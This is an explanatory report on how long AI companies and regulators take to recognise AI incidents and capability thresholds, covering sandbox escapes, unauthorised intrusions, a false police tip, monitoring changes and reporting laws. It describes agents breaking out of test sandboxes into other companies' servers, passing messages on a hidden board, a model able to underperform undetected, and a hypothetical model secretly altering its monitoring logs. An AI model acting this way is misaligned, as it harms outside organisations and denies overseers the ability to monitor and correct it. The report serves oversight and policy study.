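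Outside watchdogs can have a milder version of this conflict if they depend on the body they watch. WHO needed China's permission to send experts there in January 2020. When Tedros declared the international emergency, he said it was not a vote of no confidence in China and praised the country's response. Good interprets the praise as a way to keep China cooperating, and thinks the political downsides of a declaration probably contributed to the delay. It is only plausible that the need for access affected the timing, since the committee members who opposed a declaration on 23 January gave medical reasons for waiting.

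## How long AI companies took to recognise their own incidents

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers or misused their websites. The models were working as agents, taking many steps without a person approving each one. Agents leave logs, so investigators can often date the start of an incident to the minute. But someone has to read the logs, and the company that keeps them is usually the one that will be blamed for the incident.

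### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, test environments sealed off from the internet, but agents got out. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, ran code on 41 of its servers, and copied private data and software. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

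| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices such access, and an agent using an improvised message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that they need not stop it |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal software service |
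| 5 July | Staff open a security incident, find signs of an administrator-level break-in to the service and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI; staff begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
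| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own models were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Each company held part of the evidence, and they made the connection through a routine request. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack on its systems. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

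How long OpenAI took to recognise its incident depends on which event counts as crossing the threshold. It could be the day its agents first reached the internet from a test that should have been isolated, or the day they first broke into Hugging Face.

| | Unapproved internet access | Break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 26 May | 11 July |
| First recorded evidence | About 26 May | 16 July at the latest |
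| Evidence reaches people with authority at OpenAI | 27 June or 19 July | 17 July |
| Acknowledgement inside OpenAI | 20 July | 20 July |
| Detection lag | About 0 days | 5 days at most |
| Reporting lag | 32 or 54 days | 1 day at least |
| Decision lag | 23 days or 1 day | 3 days |
| **Recognition lag** | **55 days** | **9 days** |

The first column has two sets of figures because it is unclear who had the authority to acknowledge the problem. If the on-call staff had it, the delay was the 23 days they took to draw the right conclusion after the evidence reached them on 27 June. If only the leaders of the response team had it, almost all of the delay was reporting lag, because other staff knew things that the leaders did not. Stricter rules for responding to alerts would shorten the first kind of delay, and a better way of passing on what staff have seen would shorten the second.

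Tom's Hardware counted ten days before OpenAI told Hugging Face about the incident, but by OpenAI's own dates it took nine, and the public announcement came a day later. It is also open to argument when the threshold was crossed. OpenAI's investigation found that on 13 May an agent in an unrelated training run had used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credentials. If that counts as unauthorised access to another company, the lag was at least 68 days.

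### What OpenAI's staff could have inferred

The alert of 27 June was evidence that agents were behaving in ways the test did not allow. It came 23 days before OpenAI realised that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but it could not have been evidence of the attack, which began 14 days after the alert.

Staff had some reason to let the run continue, because agents in a hacking test are expected to scan networks for weaknesses, and an alert about scanning is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff had correctly ignored, and without that number nobody can tell whether they were following a bad rule or a sensible one that failed once. But staff already knew that the agents were passing each other messages through a shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network. A pause would also have been cheap. If it had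 cost $100,000 in lost research time and would have prevented a break-in that did $10 million of damage, then under the cost-loss rule staff should have paused the run once the chance of such a break-in passed 1%.

By 5 July, staff had much stronger evidence, because they knew that agents had taken control of a system outside their sandboxes. Staff removed the exposed credentials, blocked the agents' route, reported the flaw to the software's maker and restarted the tests two days later. This would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary software flaw, but it did not account for the possibility that the agents would look for another route, and they found one within a day.

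According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen signs of it in May and on-call staff had identified it in June. As before the Challenger launch, nobody had put the evidence together. Anyone with the May, June and July findings could have predicted that agents might reach outside systems again, though not that they would choose Hugging Face.

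OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day that they "should have". "Should have" implies that staff had enough reason to act at the time, which is easier to defend for 5 July than for 27 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI knew in late May that models were reaching the internet. One team did know, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that the people who could have stopped the tests knew too. OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs, so its account of their reasoning is incomplete.

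On 17 July, OpenAI had another chance to recognise that its own agents were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that Hugging Face had disclosed that its attackers were autonomous AI agents. Many organisations run such agents, so this did not single out OpenAI. But OpenAI's own agents had taken over an internal system less than two weeks earlier, and it contacted Hugging Face only as a possible victim itself. If OpenAI had searched its own logs that day, it might have found the cause up to three days sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, which had ended on 13 July, but OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they gained further control of its systems on 19 July.

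### Searches that began after the first disclosure

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and that the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

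The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic has not given the day, so the recognition lag can only be narrowed to between 85 and 114 days. Anthropic had stored transcripts of the runs all along, so, as at Bogoslof, whether this was detection or reporting lag depends on whether an unread record counts as evidence. The disclosure lag was much shorter, at three days for the organisations and six for the public.

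Anthropic called its review proactive and contrasted it with OpenAI's case. This is partly fair, because the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so no victim had prompted the review. But the transcripts had been available for months, and the search took about a day once it began. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the tests connected to the internet, and neither company had noticed.

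A wider search turned up a fourth, older incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It took place in January and came to light in August, a lag of about seven months. The article also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company, but it doesn't give enough detail to date the stages or to show whether Meta had searched its records before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic is therefore the only company for which the order of events is clear.

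On 4 August a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, also reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic learned of an earlier problem from an outside tip. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks before the tip arrived in April. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone with authority knew.

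### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that had already been released, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of the killer.

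The key dates come from the police statement reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police got the date of discovery from Anthropic.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | – |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 9 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 2 |

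The police therefore learned of the tip 81 days after they received it and nine days after Anthropic found it. Press accounts give one figure or the other depending on which of those two dates they count from. The 72 days before Anthropic found the tip are detection or reporting lag, as with the unread transcripts. The remaining nine days combine decision lag and disclosure lag, which can't be separated because neither the police nor Anthropic has said when during that time the company concluded that it had an incident to report.

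The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and put it at two months, though it was longer. They said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and several others as having had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic considers them much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in July.

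Both views of the harm are defensible. The police website marked the tip as spam and no detective saw it, so it wasted no investigator's time. But Anthropic was lucky. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist while Anthropic's logs contained the explanation.

The nine days are easier to excuse than the 72. Anthropic's report covered other cases involving federal, state and local agencies, and the company notified each agency and briefed the White House. Identifying every case first may have taken some of the nine days. State reporting laws cover only the more serious AI events and may not have applied to a tip that went to spam. Even so, Anthropic could have told the police about the false murder tip the day it found it, before finishing the rest of the investigation.

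Anthropic probably missed the tip in its summer searches because it was looking for something else. The July review covered cybersecurity tests. In August Anthropic also checked other recent tests, but only those of unreleased models, and it was looking for escapes from sandboxes. The model in Philadelphia had already been released and had permission to use the internet.

### Incidents that nobody has found

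These cases are on record because somebody found them, often with outside help. OpenAI made the connection through Hugging Face, Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI, and a tip exposed the contractors. Incidents that nobody found are missing, like the outbreaks that never came to WHO's attention.

Ranking companies by their published lags is misleading. Anthropic's lag of 85 to 114 days looks much worse than OpenAI's nine, but the figure exists only because Anthropic went through old transcripts and published what it found. A company that had never looked would appear to have a perfect record. If regulators or journalists punish long lags without asking how a company found the incident, they give companies a reason not to review old logs.

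Staff at a leading AI company saw a warning and let a test continue, and at least two organisations did not notice that an AI model had broken into their systems. These cases show that such failures happen, but there are too few of them to show how common the failures are or how long recognition usually takes.

Anthropic's July review comes closest to giving a rate, because it reported how much it had searched. It found six runs that led to unauthorised access among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. That is a minimum for those runs, since the review may have missed others, as its first search missed the January incident. The rate would not apply to other kinds of test or to other companies. Published searches of this size would be more informative than a list of incidents, particularly if they also included cases that looked alarming but turned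 out to be harmless.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI's most important change is that, for the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, that would not have been enough to keep it going if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI is still working out which behaviour belongs in which class, and who can stop a test or approve a restart.

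OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which it had not applied to the tests behind the Hugging Face attack. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI tested the system on a case whose outcome it already knew, after adjusting its monitors during the investigation to spot this kind of behaviour. Staff had also already had 14 days to respond to the alert of 27 June, so another alert would have helped only if they had treated it differently.

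Anthropic has added an automatic check that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when it detects an attempt to escape a test or unexpected internet access. Because the task stops before a person decides what to do, a slow response delays research but does not let the model continue. Anthropic has also asked its outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the models as they work.

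These measures were in place by the end of August, but Anthropic did not discover the Philadelphia tip until four weeks later. In October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It plans to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The cutoff removes the immediate danger even if Anthropic is slow to recognise incidents, but it also prevents the company from seeing how its models behave on the live web.

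More monitoring also gives people more alerts to judge. When Anthropic checked its training environments, it found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use longer. It is now making such warnings harder to dismiss. Greg Casar, a US congressman, has asked the company for its internal rules on when staff must tell senior management, affected organisations and the government about an incident.

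## How AI companies decide that a model has crossed a capability threshold

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, which gives them a chance to recognise a danger before it causes an incident. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The company that builds the model also sets the threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it.

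### From a trained model to a published rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. Staff run automated tests on a new model, then slower assessments with experts if it may be near a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends a rating, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. A model rated High needs safeguards before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with that model, explains that if a model has Critical cyber abilities, the safeguards must also cover OpenAI's own use of it.

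In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic similarly promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write Risk Reports that describe what the models can do, how they could cause harm and what the safeguards achieve, and assess whether the benefits justify the risk. The February version called for a new report every three to six months.

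In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi counts four parties that could veto big advances in capability: the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its "critical capability levels" so that staff can plan a response before a model reaches that level. Internal safety councils review the plan. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level.

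Earlier policies scheduled tests by effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for every sixfold increase, and Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of other improvements. Abilities can grow a lot in six months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that the length of cyber task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about 2.4-fold in six. AISI measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. Three months earlier it had put the doubling time at eight months, and newer models have since exceeded the faster projection too.

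### Why tests can come late or score too low

A test shows the minimum that a model can do. In April 2026 AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No model had done this before, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded six times in ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. But the newer version also solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

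A model might also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to, which makes any low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions, and nothing it has published suggests that Astra hid abilities in the tests behind its rating.

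High scores can mislead too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Building tests like these takes time. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its hardest simulated network, slightly longer than the doubling time it had estimated in February for the abilities it measures.

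Biological capabilities take even longer to assess, because evaluators need to measure how much a model helps a person. Automated tests can show that a model knows the relevant facts. To find out whether it makes a novice more capable, researchers need a trial in which some people have the model and others do not. When Anthropic introduced its new policy, it wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

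Even with good results, staff may disagree about what the threshold means. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability has two conditions, and meeting either is enough:

- the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
- the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal

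Two careful teams could look at the same results and disagree about how many systems count as "many".

Anthropic has tried to define its threshold for AI research more exactly. The threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast for reasons that plausibly include automation. If normal progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress, an 81-fold increase, into one. But after three months the increases would be 1.7-fold at the normal speed and threefold at the doubled speed, which may be hard to tell apart. Staff would also have to judge how much of the speed-up came from automation and how much from hiring or extra computing power.

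Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as saying that capability thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

A company could cross a cyber threshold while trying only to build a better programming assistant. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy.

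### Two standards of proof

A company can declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold once the evidence shows that it has, or as soon as the evidence no longer rules it out. The second standard is faster but produces more false alarms.

Suppose staff think there is a 4% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and each independent test it passes multiplies the odds by five. One pass raises the probability to 17%, and four in a row raise it to 96%. If each test takes a week, a company that declares a crossing above 5% would do so after one pass, three weeks sooner than a company that requires 95%, but about five in six of those early declarations would be wrong.

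Both of the main decisions of 2025 used the lower standard. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included filters for questions about weapons and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In June, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. In July, it released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

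No one can calculate a recognition lag for these declarations, because the companies did not know whether their models had crossed the threshold. If Claude Opus 4 was still below it, Anthropic made its declaration early.

### From Mythos Preview to the "Critical" rating

OpenAI applied both standards in turn to GPT-6 Astra, so the delay between them is public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity |
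| April | Claude Mythos Preview completes AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network; OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the second model to do so |
| Late July | OpenAI pauses some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, including some of Astra's |
| 6 August | After several days of striking test results, OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra |
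| 7 August | OpenAI announces this |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its results for both models |

OpenAI made the first decision quickly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes results from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the previous night, so the disclosure lag was one day. The detection lag is unknown, because Astra may have had the ability for some time before anyone tested for it, and neither this announcement nor the next one gives the date when its training began or when staff first used it. The few days are therefore a minimum for the whole recognition lag.

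Moving from the lower standard to the higher one took 26 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence gathered by then. During the new version of ExploitBench, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. This is strong evidence for the first condition, though one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems.

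The early declaration had practical effects. From 7 August, OpenAI was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it had extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. If OpenAI had waited for proof, these protections might have started nearly four weeks later. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' cyber abilities would have grown by only about 13% in that time, so most of the benefit of declaring early came from controlling a model that already existed.

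Outside testing at release gave more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on Hard challenges, up from 17% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved an Elite challenge. In September, a sceptic could still have argued that OpenAI had been too quick to declare that the model had crossed the threshold.

AISI's results made that harder to argue. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes AISI's Zero Energy test, which uses a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, so the models have to find their own. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for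 GPT-6 Astra. AISI had expected the test to remain difficult for much longer.

AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating. They relate mainly to the second condition, an attack on a hardened target. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, and the public versions would be harder to misuse.

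The outside confirmation came 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release and 14 days after GPT-6.2 Astra's. AISI finished testing the newer model four days before OpenAI released it, so the 14-day delay was mainly the time AISI took to analyse and publish the results.

A model can also be dangerous without being rated Critical. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so models without that rating had already broken into another company's servers. Those models may still have been below the threshold, since Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target. But a company that reserved its strictest internal controls for Critical models would have applied them too late.

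On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for research into making AI more capable. The wait gives staff time to find problems before the model helps build its successor. In Astra's case, 14 days would have been enough for the few days of tests behind the first announcement, but not for the 26 days OpenAI took to confirm the result. A 14-day wait therefore suits a company that acts on the lower standard.

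### How long before anyone can download the same ability

A developer can restrict its own model, but others will eventually build one just as capable. The important deadline is the release of an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run in private. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry of the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower end came from short tasks that test a single skill, and the upper end from long simulated attacks. Epoch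 AI and AISI used different tests and models, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened since July.

If the gap stays at six to seven months, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra in March or early April 2027. The time that defenders have to prepare depends on which announcement they act on:

| Defenders who start preparing after | Time left |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's first warning, 7 August | About 7 to 8 months |
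| GPT-6 Astra's release, 3 September | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI's confirmation, 1 December | About 3 to 4 months |

A bank or hospital that waited for a government body to confirm the danger would lose about half the time available to prepare. The earlier warning had less evidence behind it, but preparing mostly means fixing software flaws and improving security, which would have been useful even if Astra had turned out to be less capable.

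These dates are rough. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its tests also probably understate what open-weight models can do, because it did not try to maximize their performance. Rival companies with closed models can catch up much faster. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April, so by the end of that month no single company's safeguards could have kept people from using the ability.

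### The case against declaring early

Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks unrelated to hacking. Only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first. If a company restricts a model that turns out not to be dangerous, defenders lose a useful tool during the months when they most need it. Restrictions also limit defenders when the company is right that a model has crossed the threshold, so declaring the crossing helps them only if they get access to the model before attackers get an equivalent.

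Anthropic objects that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the cautious one will lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. The argument is stronger against committing to pause than against saying publicly that a model may be dangerous, which takes much less time.

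Fixed commitments may also lead safety staff to work on the wrong things. The person who led Anthropic's revision of its policy felt that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety efforts (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company will not follow in practice. It said the results would depend on how Anthropic carries out the change and how other companies react.

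The new policy could shorten or lengthen Anthropic's decision lag. When a company must stop training if it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, its leaders have a strong reason to find that the model is just below it. Removing that requirement makes a crossing easier to admit, but it also makes the admission less useful to outsiders, who can no longer count on any particular response.

As models get better at hiding their abilities, tests will rule out less, and a company using the lower standard might eventually be unable to rule out any danger in any new model. It would then declare a crossing every time, and its declarations would be as uninformative as an alert level that never falls. Declaring in two steps, as OpenAI did with Astra, reduces the problem. The company can first bring in measures that are easy to reverse, such as extra monitoring, and hold off on more burdensome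 restrictions until it has better evidence.

### The missing risk assessments

A company can also fail to publish a rating it said it would produce. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times that year. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The complaint concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework from May 2026, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in the May framework that it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

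*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explains how its practices fit regulators' requirements.

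For cyberattacks, this is a reasonable answer to the safety concern, whatever its legal merits, because OpenAI published the Critical rating and the evidence for it, so a tier would have added little. It is a weak answer on loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human direction, because the Preparedness Framework has no rating for it. OpenAI does publish tests of whether its models respect restrictions, and reported that Astra did better on them than its predecessor. But those results don't show which tier OpenAI thinks a model belongs in, or what result would move it to a higher one. If the risk has passed one of OpenAI's own thresholds, there is no public date on which the company recognised it.

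## What AI reporting laws require and when their deadlines start

An AI company may have a legal duty to tell a government about an incident within days of recognising it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all set such deadlines. The deadlines limit disclosure lag, and some also limit decision lag, but none limits the time a company takes to notice that something has gone wrong.

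### Who must report, and to whom

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, came first. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) and the Illinois law copy most of its wording. All three apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

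The EU's AI Act covers models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. Its Code of Practice explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has declined and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The state columns in the table below follow the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most of the EU column comes from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, but the starting point and fines come from the Code and the Act.

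| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Frontier developers | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations deployed in the EU |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
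| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| The deadline starts when the company | Discovers the incident | Determines that it occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Learns enough to reasonably believe it occurred | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
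| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |

The Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

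California and New York can fine only large developers for failing to report, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty. The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. A developer with $500 million in revenue would risk 0.2% of it for one violation of SB 53, compared with at least 3% in the EU.

Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). Some of the law's requirements, including annual independent audits, do not begin until 2028. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government might challenge any of the three laws under a December 2025 executive order against burdensome state rules on AI.

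### Why the starting point can matter more than the length

If the reporting period starts *s* days after an incident and lasts *D* days, a report is still on time *s* + *D* days after the incident. The law sets *D*, but *s* depends mostly on how closely the company monitors its models.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a model working inside an AI company secretly alters the logs that staff use to monitor it, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is a critical safety incident in both California and New York. Nobody checks the logs until 30 April, 60 days later, when an engineer finds the changes and the company concludes the same day that its model made them. The company must report the incident by 15 May under California's SB 53 and by 3 May under New York's RAISE Act, so it could report on time 75 days after the incident in California and 63 days after it in New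 York. Checking the logs every week would have allowed the company to start both reporting periods at least 53 days earlier, a much larger gain than the 12 days saved by New York's shorter deadline.

The starting point matters even more when evidence arrives gradually. Suppose the engineer can see on 30 April that the model probably altered the logs, but the company investigates for another 40 days before it is sure. SB 53 does not define discovery, so the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 9 June and has until 24 June to report it. Under RAISE, the report would be due on 3 May if the facts on 30 April supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Of the 52 days between the two deadlines, 40 come from the different starting points and 12 from the different lengths of the reporting periods.

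A reasonable-belief standard therefore makes it harder for a company to delay a report by putting off a conclusion, as General Motors did with its ignition switch. RAISE leaves some room for argument. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets the deadline at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company might claim that it can choose the later date. The senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, supports the stricter reading, that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Illinois avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the reference to a determination.

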